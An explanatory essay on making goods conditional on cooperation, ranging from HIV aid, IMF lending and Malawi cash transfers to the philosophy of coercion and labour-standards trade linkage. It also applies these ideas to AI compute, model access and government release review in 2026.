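# Conditioning access to goods on cooperation: when the condition undermines the good's purpose

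## What does it mean to make a good conditional on cooperation?

Conditionality is the practice of attaching conditions to something that others need. Most of the writing on it concerns foreign aid and international lending. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries short of foreign currency, and in return their governments agree to change their economic policies. Aid donors have asked for lower carbon emissions or help in limiting migration. Similarly, governments may open their markets only to countries that meet certain standards. The practice extended to the most capable AI models in June 2026, when OpenAI held back the public launch of one at the US government's request.

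A condition is a requirement that the recipient must meet to get or keep the good. Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza (2023), in *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality*, concede that all aid is in some sense conditional, since somebody always has to sign an agreement or qualify under a rule. They count only aid with at least one explicit condition, but admit that even this definition is hard to apply, because a donor may favour its geopolitical allies without writing that down. They also cite the economists Bourguignon and Gunning's point that conditionality requires two parties who want different things. If the recipient would have met the condition anyway, imposing it changes nothing.

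Barder (2005), in *What sort of conditions should there be on aid*, recalls a mission to a very poor country on which a large donor tied future aid to conditions it knew the country had already met, so that it could show people at home that it paid for performance. Guillaumont and colleagues cite a more mixed case, in which interviews in small island states found governments that accepted conditions for risky reforms they already favoured so that they could blame the donors.

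### A donor, a ministry and its patients

A foreign donor might pay for a country's antiretroviral drugs, the daily medicine that keeps HIV in check. The country's health ministry receives the drugs and runs the clinics, and patients take them. The donor is the provider, which controls the good and sets the condition. The ministry, backed by the government, is the partner, which decides whether to meet the condition. The patients are the beneficiaries, the people the drugs are meant to help.

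In many bargains the partner and the beneficiary are the same person, as when a bank asks a borrower for collateral. In the clinic case, the ministry can refuse a condition and the patients bear the loss. Barder explains that losing the aid may make little difference to a government's political position, because aid often goes to marginal communities with little political power and donors take much of the credit for it.

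Suppose the donor now announces that it will keep sending the drugs only if the government votes with it at the United Nations. This is linkage, which means making a benefit in one field depend on conduct in another. In *The Politics of Linkage* (1980), Arthur Stein defined it for states as one state making its course of action on an issue contingent on what another state does in a different issue area. A donor who asks the ministry to lock the drug store also attaches a condition, but the condition is in the same field as the benefit.

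In *International Trade and Labor Standards* (2006), Barry and Reddy define linkage as an arrangement in which someone's rights depend on their conduct, as when only people who have paid taxes may draw a social benefit. They distinguish this from an agency simply having two aims. A donor can fund clinics and press for fair elections in the same country, even from the same office, without making one depend on the other. Their definition doesn't require punishment, so it includes a scheme that gives extra trading opportunities to countries with decent labour standards and takes nothing from the rest.

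People link a good to cooperation because the good is often easier to withhold than the result they want. Perez, in *Multiple Regimes, Issue Linkage, and International Cooperation* (2005), sets out this reasoning for climate policy. Nobody can shut a country out of a stable climate, so each government is tempted to leave cutting emissions to others. But the members of a trade bloc can deny its benefits to outsiders, so tying those benefits to climate cooperation gives free-riders something to lose. Linkage can also help when an agreement benefits country A and hurts country B, because A can compensate B by cooperating on another issue.

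States can also agree to rule out such conditions. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) compares three legal regimes. Under conditionality, cooperation in one area is a condition for cooperation in another. Under separation, states may not use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another. Under open rules, states can choose whether to link the areas.

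### Reward or withdrawal, before or after

Providers can promise a gain or threaten a loss, either before cooperation begins or once it is under way. Koch (2015) uses these two distinctions to classify conditionality in *A typology of political conditionality beyond aid*. This classification gives four cases when applied to the clinics.

| | Before supply begins | While supply continues |
|---|---|---|
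| Reward | The donor promises to start shipments once the ministry has built secure stores. | The donor adds clinics in each year that the ministry publishes honest stock counts. |
| Withdrawal | The donor cuts some other benefit until the ministry agrees to build the stores. | The donor suspends shipments after an audit finds drugs missing. |

The European Union offers a reward beforehand when it promises membership to countries that first reform themselves. Threats at that stage are rare. The examples of such threats that Guillaumont and colleagues take from Koch also involve the EU, which has put diplomatic pressure on candidate countries during accession talks to reform faster.

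Real programmes mix the types. The IMF asks for "prior actions", steps a government takes before the Fund approves the money, and then pays most loans in instalments, with periodic reviews. If the government misses a numerical target, the Fund's board may waive it when the programme looks likely to succeed anyway. The timing matters a good deal to the patients, because they wait for their drugs if the ministry must act first, but already depend on them if the donor checks later and has to decide whether to stop.

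A provider must also choose whether to check the partner's actions or their results. The donor can ask the ministry to train nurses or to reduce deaths. Asking for results lets the ministry choose its own methods, but deaths may rise for reasons outside its control, and a fair assessment has to account for those reasons.

Whether something counts as a reward or a withdrawal depends on the baseline, the situation we compare it with. A donor that has shipped drugs to a ministry for ten years may present renewal as a new offer, while the ministry sees it as a threat to stop the shipments.

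### What a good is for

The purpose of a good is the result its provider wants it to achieve, such as treating patients or repairing software flaws. The obvious place to look for it is the provider's mandate, which some providers write down carefully. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* (2002), which still apply, programmes aim primarily to solve a member's balance of payments problem (roughly, its difficulty in paying what it owes abroad) without measures that destroy national or international prosperity, and to make its external finances sound while fostering sustainable growth.

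Mandates can mislead, though. Barder's example is the Pergau Dam in Malaysia, whose stated aim was to generate electricity. Britain gave aid to build it even though the British government had concluded there were more cost-effective ways to generate the power. A British construction firm led the consortium that held the contract.

It helps to ask what people rely on. Patients with HIV arrange their lives around a drug they must take every day, and a ministry that expects donated drugs may not budget for its own. People can come to rely on a good more than its provider first intended. It also helps to ask what would make people call the effort a failure. If the shipments arrive but patients die because no nurse is there to treat them, the programme has failed. If the patients recover and their government then votes against the donor at the United Nations, the donor's foreign minister might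 call the effort a failure, but nobody at the clinic would.

The minister need not be cynical, because many goods have several purposes. The IMF attaches conditions partly to help the borrower and partly to ensure repayment, so that other countries can use the money later. Guillaumont and colleagues find that donors use aid to encourage economic reform, defend human rights, slow climate change and serve their own interests, for instance through agreements that limit migration. If a donor supplied the drugs partly to win an ally, stopping them when the ally defects is consistent with that purpose, even though it ends the treatment.

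The provider and recipient can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a condition has defeated the good's purpose. If the provider alone decides what that purpose is, it could define it broadly enough to include whatever it wants, and every condition would then serve the purpose. Other people can at least observe what users rely on the good for and what those users would count as failure.

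### Related and unrelated conditions

A related condition helps the good serve its purpose or keeps it from causing harm. A donor of drugs sets related conditions when it asks for locked stores, trained nurses and honest stock counts. An unrelated condition requires something the purpose does not need, such as a vote at the United Nations or access to minerals, which the United States has sought in talks over health aid to Zambia. The distinction depends on what the condition does for the good, not on the donor's motive. Stock counts help drugs reach patients even if the donor asks for them out of suspicion.

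The IMF applies a stricter test to its lending. It should normally set a condition only if it expects the programme's goals to fail without it, or if the condition is necessary to monitor the programme, protect the Fund's money or carry out its founding rules. Conditions outside the Fund's core business, which includes budgets, exchange rates and banking, are allowed but may need a more detailed justification. The Fund also limits conditions to things reasonably within the borrower's direct or indirect control.

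Some conditions are hard to classify. Suppose a donor supplies drugs to clinics in a country where police arrest gay men under the criminal code, and many of these men stay away from the clinics out of fear. A demand that the police keep away from the clinics plainly concerns treatment. A demand that parliament repeal the law is harder to classify. Repeal would probably bring in some patients, so the drugs would treat more people. But it would also change the law far beyond the clinics, the donor may want it for its own sake, and the health ministry cannot deliver it. Counting the patients whom the law keeps away would help to classify the condition, but someone would still have to judge how much repeal must help treatment for the demand to count as concerning treatment.

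The same difficulty arises with aid to whole countries. Guillaumont and colleagues cite a statistical study by Douch and others (2022), which found that aid was significantly more effective where governments promote human rights. If so, a human-rights condition looks like a way of making aid work, though donors also defend it as right in itself. Budgets raise a similar problem because, as Barder points out, a donor who pays for a highway frees the government to spend its own road money on rural health services or weapons. The donor might then argue that a condition on the entire budget protects the purpose of its gift.

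Legal scholars have disagreed about how much such connections matter. Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, borrows the political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between constructing a connection between two issues and pointing out one that already exists. Trachtman (2002) replies, in effect, that every link between trade and another issue is constructed, because the decision to link is always political. In his example, the United States declines to trade with Myanmar until Myanmar meets standards on human rights or democracy. Both points can be right. Fear of arrest may keep patients away from a clinic whatever the donor decides, but the donor still chooses whether to make its drugs conditional on ending the arrests.

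### Compute, model access and permission to release

Three goods in AI now raise these questions. The first is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Companies and governments want it to build their own models or use existing ones. Chip makers and data-centre owners hold it, and the US government influences where it goes by licensing exports of advanced chips. The licensing rules have been unstable. After the Trump administration promised to replace its predecessor's rule, the law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed stricter worldwide licensing and new controls aimed at smuggling hotspots among the options. Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it, know the amount before training starts and tie it to expensive hardware, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026),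 though the amount a developer uses is only a rough screen for how dangerous the resulting model will be.

Access to a model means being able to use it, often through the developer's own servers, which lets the developer cut a user off. Businesses want access for their work, and security staff want it to find flaws in software. External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, cannot do their testing without it. The developer normally decides who gets access, but governments have begun to take part. When OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Altman did not object to safety testing, but said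 publicly, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Chinese officials have met technology firms to discuss restricting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*.

Permission to release is approval to offer a model to the public. It gives the developer access to the market and users access to the model, and the review beforehand gives officials a chance to find threats while few people can exploit them. No such permission formally exists in American law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to share frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, with the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory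 licence, and a commentary on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the company switched both off for all users. The government eased the controls in stages over the following weeks, after Anthropic put certain safeguards in place. In July the department reportedly approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after further government tests (Dawn, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, regards the review as voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The administration reportedly settled the review's detailed framework in August but declined to publish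 it. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The roles from the clinic also apply when a developer seeks the government's permission to release a model. The developer is the partner, the government is the provider, and the people who would use the model are the beneficiaries. Once the developer has permission, it becomes the provider of access and can set its own conditions.

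People also have different reasons for sharing AI compute or models with other countries, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several. Some people want to support economic growth, some want poorer countries to be able to direct their own technology, and some want geopolitical gains, including partners in governing AI. Requiring the recipient to cooperate on safety closely fits the aim of finding partners. But a country that wanted compute so that it could depend less on foreign powers may think the same condition defeats the purpose of having it.

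For chips, models and medicine alike, the question is when a provider can make access to a good conditional on cooperation without undermining the good's purpose.

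## How can a condition defeat the purpose of the good?

A condition defeats the purpose of a good when the provider ends up further from the result it wanted than if it had given the good freely. This can happen even when the condition wins cooperation. For example, a donor may get a government's vote at the United Nations but wreck its own HIV programme during the months the government takes to decide. A condition can do this damage in five ways, sometimes in several of them.

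### The condition shuts out the people the good is for

A condition can defeat a good's purpose by excluding people the good was meant to help. Those who struggle to meet the condition are often the ones in greatest need. If a city offered hostel beds only to homeless people who stay sober, the people left outside on the coldest nights would mostly be heavy drinkers, who need the beds at least as badly as anyone.

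Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, measured this effect in Zomba, a district of Malawi. They followed 2,284 girls and young women who were unmarried and in school at the start. In some randomly chosen areas, families received about 10 dollars after each month in which the girl had attended at least 80% of school days. In other areas families got similar sums with no condition, and in the rest they got nothing.

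The condition improved schooling. Unconditional payments reduced dropout only 43% as much as conditional payments did, and only girls who received conditional payments did measurably better on tests than girls who received nothing. However, only unconditional payments clearly reduced marriage and pregnancy. After two years, 18% of the girls who received nothing had married. Unconditional payments cut that share by 44% and the share who had ever been pregnant by 27%. The difference between the two kinds of payment came entirely from girls who had left school, who kept receiving money if it was unconditional and lost it if it was conditional.

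Attendance was a related and fairly good condition if the programme existed to educate girls, but if it existed to protect poor girls, the condition cut off those at most risk of early marriage. Baird and colleagues conclude that such conditions can "undermine the social protection dimension" of cash transfers. However, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) found in *When the Money Runs Out* that the gains in marriage and pregnancy outcomes from unconditional money faded quickly once the payments stopped.

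A family in Zomba could decide whether to meet the condition, but HIV patients in Zambia depended on their government's decision. The United States, through its AIDS programme PEPFAR, paid for 84% of Zambia's HIV programme in 2024, and 1.3 million Zambians take antiretroviral drugs. Cullinan (2026) reports in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* that a new health agreement was then delayed for ten months while Washington pushed for better access to Zambia's minerals and for changes to its mining and farming rules. According to a leaked State Department memo, the United States would secure its priorities only if it showed it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". PEPFAR's chief science officer resigned in protest.

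The American ambassador called the alleged link "absolutely and patently false" (*Zambia blasts the U.S. over a $2 billion health deal*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and Zambia's foreign minister blamed the delay partly on American demands for health data. The denial is hard to reconcile with the memo, or with the embassy's December 2025 announcement of a grant package in exchange for collaboration in mining. The two governments signed the health deal in October 2026 and left minerals to separate talks. *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026) reports that Zambia got better terms than its neighbours. Holding out may therefore have helped the government, although its patients' treatment was at stake while it bargained.

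### Withholding the good harms people outside the bargain

Some goods also protect people who don't receive them. Withholding such a good from people who refuse a condition puts those around them at risk, and sometimes the provider too. For example, if a town vaccinates only the children of parents who have paid their taxes, the unvaccinated children can infect taxpayers' babies who are too young for the vaccine.

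Microsoft faced this problem with pirated copies of Windows. In July 2005 it began requiring users to prove that their copy was genuine before they could download updates, but it exempted security fixes. David Lazar, the programme's director, explained the exemption to Galli (2005), in *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies*, as a trade-off between turning pirates into customers and "the public health on the Internet". An attacker who takes over an unpatched computer can use it to attack others, including those of people who paid. According to Microsoft's *About Genuine Windows*, every copy still gets critical security updates, while many other updates go only to genuine copies. This gives the company some leverage over pirates without leaving their machines open to attack.

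England's National Health Service (NHS) makes a similar distinction. Under the government's guidance *Charging overseas visitors in England*, hospitals charge many foreign visitors for treatment. But they must not charge for diagnosing or treating sexually transmitted infections or a list of other diseases, including HIV and tuberculosis, unless the patient travelled to England for that purpose. The British Medical Association's *Access to healthcare for overseas visitors* gives protection against public health risks and humanitarian concern among the reasons for the free services. The government's page *NHS cost recovery* records the addition of hantavirus to the list, with rules on charges from 1 May 2026.

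A provider may sometimes be right to withhold a protective good. The economic model in *Let the Pirates Patch?* compares a software company that gives security patches to everyone with one that gives them only to paying users. In the model, giving patches to everyone can be best for society when the authorities do little against piracy, but restricting them can be better when enforcement is strong. A company may also restrict patches as a substitute for spending money on security, and society can lose a great deal when it does. The condition can therefore raise the company's sales and still harm the public.

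### Meeting the condition spoils the good

Sometimes the partner meets the condition and receives the good, but by then the good is no longer worth having. Testing is the clearest case. A tester needs fees from the party it tests, or access to what it is testing. If that party provides these only to lenient testers, testers learn to be lenient and their reports stop revealing faults. For example, a vehicle inspection station may pass a smoky car because the owner would go elsewhere next year if it failed. Its certificate is then no longer evidence that the car is clean.

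In Chile, private companies inspect vehicles. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that stations began to misreport results as soon as they had to compete. Giving each local market to a single company meant that car owners couldn't punish a station for an honest result by going to a competitor. This reduced the share of cars that passed and permanently lowered emissions, without making the service worse.

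Developers of AI models hold similar power over external evaluators. Outside evaluations of frontier models typically happen because the developer has agreed to them or is paying for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so the developer controls the terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the audit's scope, and in some cases may have been able to veto the publication of bad results. The developer doesn't have to state the condition, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back can infer it. A dropout in Malawi knows she has lost her payment, but the effect on an evaluation is hard to see from outside because a lenient report looks much like an honest one about a safe model.

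### People stop trusting or seeking the good

To enforce a condition, a provider has to check who meets it. Checking creates records, such as names and addresses, and people who fear how others will use them may stay away even if they meet the condition. For example, if a clinic must report its patients' immigration status to the police, a woman with valid papers may stop going because her husband has none.

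Something close to this has happened with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Applicants must show that their immigration status makes them eligible, and for decades officials promised not to use the information for immigration enforcement. The Trump administration dropped the promise in 2025. NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that after a court ruling that December, Medicaid could give immigration officers identifying details of people in the country unlawfully, and could also share other data in the 28 states that had not sued. One mother told NPR she feared that the insurance keeping her disabled daughter alive could lead to the family's detention, although they all had legal status. A Los Angeles clinic described a patient who gave up her coverage out of fear and came back because she needed her medication.

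Surveys suggest that such fears are common. The health research organisation KFF (2025) asked immigrants whether they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care for fear of drawing attention to someone's immigration status. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share who said yes rose from 27% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. Nearly half of that group said they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration worries. The survey can't separate the effect of data sharing from that of the arrests going on at the same time. Among immigrants as a whole, cost remained a much more common reason for skipping care.

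More direct evidence comes from Pakistan, although it concerns a deception rather than a condition. In July 2011 Pakistanis learnt that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children of different ages across districts and found that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist groups, relative to districts with little. The vaccines had not changed, but parents now had a reason to think that the people offering them wanted something else. An unrelated condition can give recipients the same reason.

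### The partner turns to another supplier

A condition gives the partner a reason to look elsewhere. If another supplier offers the good on easier terms, the partner accepts, and the provider loses both the cooperation it asked for and any influence over how the partner uses the good. Suppose a development bank will finance a dam only if the government compensates the villagers whose land it will flood. If a second lender doesn't require compensation, the government can build the same dam and leave the villagers with less than they would have received if the first bank had settled for partial compensation.

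The provider may also weaken its conditions to keep the partner. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions to its loans for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Aid from the established Western donors rarely had any effect, and when it did, the Bank's conditions became stricter. Hernandez infers that the Bank was trying to stay competitive as a lender, though later research has questioned whether Chinese aid loosens the Bank's terms. If he is right, the number of suppliers matters less than whether one of them demands less. The loss also depends on which conditions the provider drops. A bank that stops asking for an unrelated policy change loses some leverage, but if it drops the requirement to compensate the villagers, the project may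 do real harm.

### When does a condition pay?

A provider has to weigh these losses against the cooperation the condition produces. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates if the provider gives the good freely, and q the chance if the provider makes the good conditional on cooperation. Let V be the value of the cooperation itself. Once given, the good is worth B1 if the partner cooperates and B0 if the partner doesn't. If the partner neither gets the good nor cooperates, the outcome is worth zero.

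If the provider gives the good freely, the partner receives it either way. The expected value, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is

pB1 + (1 − p)B0 + pV

If the provider sets a condition, only a cooperating partner receives the good, so the expected value is

q(B1 + V)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the condition pays only if

(q − p)(B1 + V) > (1 − p)B0

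The left side is the gain from the extra cooperation. The right side is what the good would have achieved, if given freely, with a partner who did not cooperate. Suppose the condition raises the chance of cooperation from p = 0.3 to q = 0.7, cooperation is worth V = 50, and the good is worth B1 = 100 with cooperation. The result then depends on B0.

| Value of the good without cooperation (B0) | Given freely | Given on condition | Result |
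|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (works just as well) | 115 | 105 | The condition loses by 10 |
| 50 (works half as well) | 80 | 105 | The condition wins by 25 |
| −100 (does harm) | −25 | 105 | The condition wins by 130 |

A vaccine belongs in the top row if the condition is a vote at the United Nations, because it protects a child however the government votes. Drugs that spoil in badly run stores might belong in the middle row if the condition is better storage. A sample of a dangerous virus belongs in the bottom row if the condition is that the laboratory keeps it secure, because a careless laboratory might let it escape. Withholding a good until the recipient cooperates does little harm when the good would be useless or dangerous without cooperation, and much more when it works regardless. With these numbers, the condition does more harm than good once B0 rises above about 86.

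The Malawi experiment gives rough values for p and q. About 61% of the girls were still in school at the end with unconditional money (p = 0.61), and the condition would have kept another 8% (q = 0.69). The remaining 31% would have left either way. At these values, the condition does more good than unconditional money only if a girl's schooling and the money she receives while in school are together worth nearly five times what the money is worth to a girl who has dropped out. That standard is demanding, but it ignores the cost of the payments. Families under the condition received 19% less money on average, and a programme could spend the savings on more girls.

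Benefits to bystanders belong in both B0 and B1, because a security patch on a pirated computer protects other people's computers whether or not its owner ever pays. Suppose the provider in the middle row had left out a benefit of 100 to bystanders, which the good produces whoever receives it. Including it raises B0 to 150 and B1 to 200, so free provision yields 180 and the condition yields 175. The condition was better by 25 before this correction but is now worse by 5, because the provider withholds the good three times in ten and bystanders then get nothing.

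A condition that spoils the good lowers B1 only under conditional provision. If a test is worth 100 when the tester is free to be honest but 60 when it has to please the developer, the condition in the middle row yields 0.7 × (60 + 50) = 77, against 80 for free provision. Distrust has a similar effect if patients avoid the clinics even after their government has cooperated. Another supplier mainly lowers q, and at q = 0.5 the condition in the middle row yields 75, which is 5 less than free provision. In the bottom row, a rival supplier also means that withholding virus samples no longer prevents the harm, because a laboratory that refuses to secure them can get them elsewhere.

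### What the test leaves out

The provider usually has to guess q, and partners have good reason to insist that they will never give in. The provider must also judge whether the partner believes it would really withhold the good. In the middle row, the condition is better than giving the good freely only if q is above about 0.53, so a provider that expected 0.7 would do worse by imposing the condition if q turned out to be 0.5.

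The test also treats the decision as a one-time choice. If a provider always gives freely, partners may stop cooperating because they get the good anyway, which would lower p over time. Withholding may make the provider's next threat more credible, but it also gives partners time and a motive to find other suppliers. These effects work in opposite directions, and the numbers above aren't enough to determine which is larger.

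The calculation also leaves out fairness. It adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so a mining company's profit can cancel out a patient's lost treatment. Someone who thinks a donor may never use patients this way will still object even if the total is positive.

Even someone who accepts the trade needs a common unit for V and B, and access to copper has no obvious equivalent in years of HIV treatment. The provider usually chooses the exchange rate, and a high enough V will justify any condition that raises the chance of cooperation. In the top row, raising V from 50 to 80 turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 2, although nothing has changed for the people who need the good.

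## When is it fair to tie a benefit in one field to conduct in another?

A condition can do more good than harm and still wrong the people who lose the benefit. If a donor cuts off a country's HIV drugs to win a vote at the United Nations, the natural complaint is that people should get medicine because they are ill, regardless of how their government votes. Philosophers have tried to turn this complaint into an argument, with mixed success.

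### Does a good's purpose decide who should get it?

In "The Idea of Equality" (1962, reprinted in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005), Bernard Williams starts from a principle that looks almost empty, that we should be able to give some general reason whenever we treat people differently. He then argues that not everything can count as a reason. A ruler who executed everyone whose name contained three Rs would be imposing his will, not following an unusual moral principle.

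The principle is more persuasive when Williams applies it to medical care. He holds that, prevention aside, the proper reason to treat people is that they are ill. Where treatment costs money, two people with the same illness get different care because one is richer. Wealth explains who gets treated but isn't a reason to treat them. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare set out the argument in three steps: our reasons for giving a good to one person rather than another should reflect our reasons for providing it at all; we provide medical care to make sick people well; so it should go to people who are sick.

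By this reasoning, a government's vote is no better a reason to withhold drugs than a patient's bank balance. Conditions related to the treatment are still fair. For example, a clinic that tests patients before starting them on a risky drug is still deciding on medical grounds.

Michael Walzer widened the argument in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that a good should be distributed according to a society's shared understanding of it. Public office should go to the qualified and care to the sick, and money should buy only what is properly for sale. In his view, it is unjust when people can use one good to obtain unrelated ones, as when the rich buy verdicts. Barry and Reddy quote his remark that "citizens can't trade their votes for hats". These shared understandings change over time. Walzer observes that medieval Christians organised the cure of souls for everyone and left the cure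 of bodies largely to those who could pay, and that modern societies have more or less reversed this.

Walzer's version is therefore hard to use across borders. People in one country may roughly agree on what a hospital is for. But if a donor regards its aid as diplomacy and the ministry receiving it regards it as treatment, they have no shared understanding for Walzer to appeal to.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian, answered Williams in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by comparing doctors to barbers. If medical need is the only proper ground for distributing medical care, then presumably barbering need is the only proper ground for distributing haircuts. Yet a barber who picks customers for their conversation does no wrong to the person who most needs a haircut. Nozick asks why the internal goal of the activity should bind a doctor when it doesn't bind a barber. According to teaching notes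 from Pomona College, his underlying objection is that Williams looks only at who receives care and ignores the rights of those who would have to provide it, who are ultimately the people paying the doctors.

Nozick is right that knowing what medicine is for helps us judge whether a treatment has worked but doesn't tell us who has to supply it. Still, there are good reasons to treat doctors and barbers differently. A diabetic who can't get insulin dies, while a man whose barber turns him away can find another or go without a haircut. The state also bars unlicensed people from practising medicine, which leaves a rejected patient with fewer places to go, and in many countries taxpayers help to train doctors. These facts about need, alternatives and public support can justify a duty to treat the sick, but they would also justify a duty for barbers if people needed haircuts to survive.

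The reply also justifies less than it seems to. Nozick was defending people's control over their own labour and property, and an official who runs an aid programme is spending neither. If the legislature voted the money for HIV treatment, an official who withholds it to win a diplomatic favour looks more like a hospital porter selling places in the queue than a barber choosing his customers.

### When is a conditional offer coercive?

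A partner may also complain that the provider left it no real choice. Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) is the usual starting point. Nozick distinguishes threats, which normally coerce people, from offers, which normally don't. He compares what the proposer will do if the recipient refuses with the normal and expected course of events. If refusing would leave the recipient worse off than that baseline, the proposal is a threat.

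"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual routine, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick suggests using the one the recipient would prefer, so the proposal is a threat.

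In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline and argues that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer has no right to make it and the recipient has no reasonable alternative to accepting. For example, a surgeon tells a patient that he will die without an operation and asks for the normal fee. The patient has no reasonable alternative, but his consent is valid because the surgeon has a right to make the proposal.

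Suppose a donor tells a health ministry that it will send next year's HIV drugs only if the government votes with it at the United Nations. If the donor is in the third year of a five-year supply agreement, it already owes the ministry those drugs. Threatening to withhold them is coercion if no other supplier can step in by January. Now suppose the donor has never worked in the country, has promised nothing and has no other duty to help. It sets the same condition, and the patients need the drugs just as badly. But refusing would leave the ministry where it was, so the donor is making an offer, however hard it is to turn down.

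A donor that has shipped drugs for ten years without promising to continue is a borderline case. On Nozick's account, putting a condition on the next shipment is a threat, because the ministry would normally have received it. On Wertheimer's account, it depends on whether ten years of supply gave the ministry a claim to more. Barry and Reddy raise the same problem about trade. They suggest that a country may act unacceptably if it shuts out another country's exports after producers there have come to depend on its market, especially if it encouraged that dependence.

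Barry and Reddy add that the status quo is not automatically the right baseline. That seems correct, since otherwise a provider could turn any threat into an offer by cutting supplies a year beforehand.

An offer that doesn't coerce can still exploit. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that the victim may agree willingly and even gain from the deal. The new donor might ask for mining rights worth fifty times as much as the drugs. The ministry gains because its patients live, but the donor has used their illness to get a price that a country with other suppliers would never pay. A donor that coerces should drop the threat and deliver what it owes, while one that exploits should ask for less. If it walked away instead, the patients would be worse off than under the unfair deal.

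Barry and Reddy think that even an offer can sometimes coerce. They imagine a desperately poor country, Haitiopia, which rich countries want to bring into a labour scheme. On what they call a proceduralist view, Haitiopia joins freely as long as it is allowed to say no. On a substantivist view, the outcomes matter too, and Haitiopia may be too poor to seriously consider refusing a large benefit. But the substantivist view risks condemning generous help on mild conditions, since a desperate country would find that impossible to refuse too. Offers to desperate countries seem objectionable because they make unfair terms easy to obtain, and the idea of exploitation already covers that objection.

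### Tying trade to labour standards

The most detailed attempt to design a fair link is *International Trade and Labor Standards*, in which Barry and Reddy ask whether a country's rights to trade should depend on its efforts to improve wages and working conditions. Many people think disagreement on this question helped wreck the World Trade Organization's 1999 talks in Seattle. Barry and Reddy use the core standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, as a rough guide to the minimum. These standards are the right to organise and bargain collectively, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work.

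The dispute is only over making rights in one field depend on conduct in another, which the authors call rights linkage. Critics can accept agency linkage, where one body pursues both aims, and evaluation linkage, where an outcome is judged by both. For example, an economist could count factory conditions when judging a trade policy, and even want one agency to oversee both trade and working conditions, but still deny that the agency should ever close a market to punish a government.

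Barry and Reddy apply two tests to rights linkage. Effectiveness is the factual question of whether trade and labour standards together would do better with the link or without it. Appropriateness covers moral reasons other than results. They compare it with taking the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes, which some people find fitting and others wrong, whatever its effect on the crime rate. A donor can settle at most the question of effectiveness by calculating gains and losses.

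They then ask what a scheme would need to escape each of five objections. They therefore defend only schemes with certain features, and concede much of the case against the rest.

The most damaging objection, if true, is that linkage defeats its own purpose or achieves nothing. Rich countries might use complaints about labour as an excuse to keep out cheap imports. Higher wages might reduce the number of export jobs, and workers who lose them could end up in worse jobs elsewhere. The economist T. N. Srinivasan argued that parents send a child to work only when the family is better off that way, so a strictly enforced ban without compensation makes very poor families poorer.

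To address the worry about protectionism, Barry and Reddy would give the decision to an impartial body, so that no country judges its own complaint, and would ask rich countries to open their markets further to countries that improve their labour standards. On jobs, they point out that if labour makes up a fifth of a product's cost, doubling the cost of labour adds only 20% to the total, which may not wipe out a poor country's advantage. Buyers would also find it harder to move to a cheaper neighbour if many poor countries raised their standards together. Barry and Reddy would apply the standards to the whole economy so that employers couldn't just move bad practices out of the export factories.

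They reply to Srinivasan that what holds for one family need not hold for all. If no children work, employers have fewer workers to choose from and may have to pay adults more, perhaps enough for families to manage without a child's earnings. How often wages would rise that far is uncertain, and they accept that families may need compensation. They also accept that some poor workers could lose, but deny that this would show the scheme had harmed the group it was meant to help. That is a fair point about the group, but a seamstress who loses her job could reasonably ask why she should be the one to lose out.

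### Should labour and trade have separate institutions?

Other critics accept that linkage might work but think another approach would work better. Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist and defender of free trade, favours a "two-track approach" that pursues labour standards at the ILO and trade at the World Trade Organization. Reddy and Barry (2007), in a letter to the *Financial Times*, quote his claim that this approach follows from the principles of efficient policy design.

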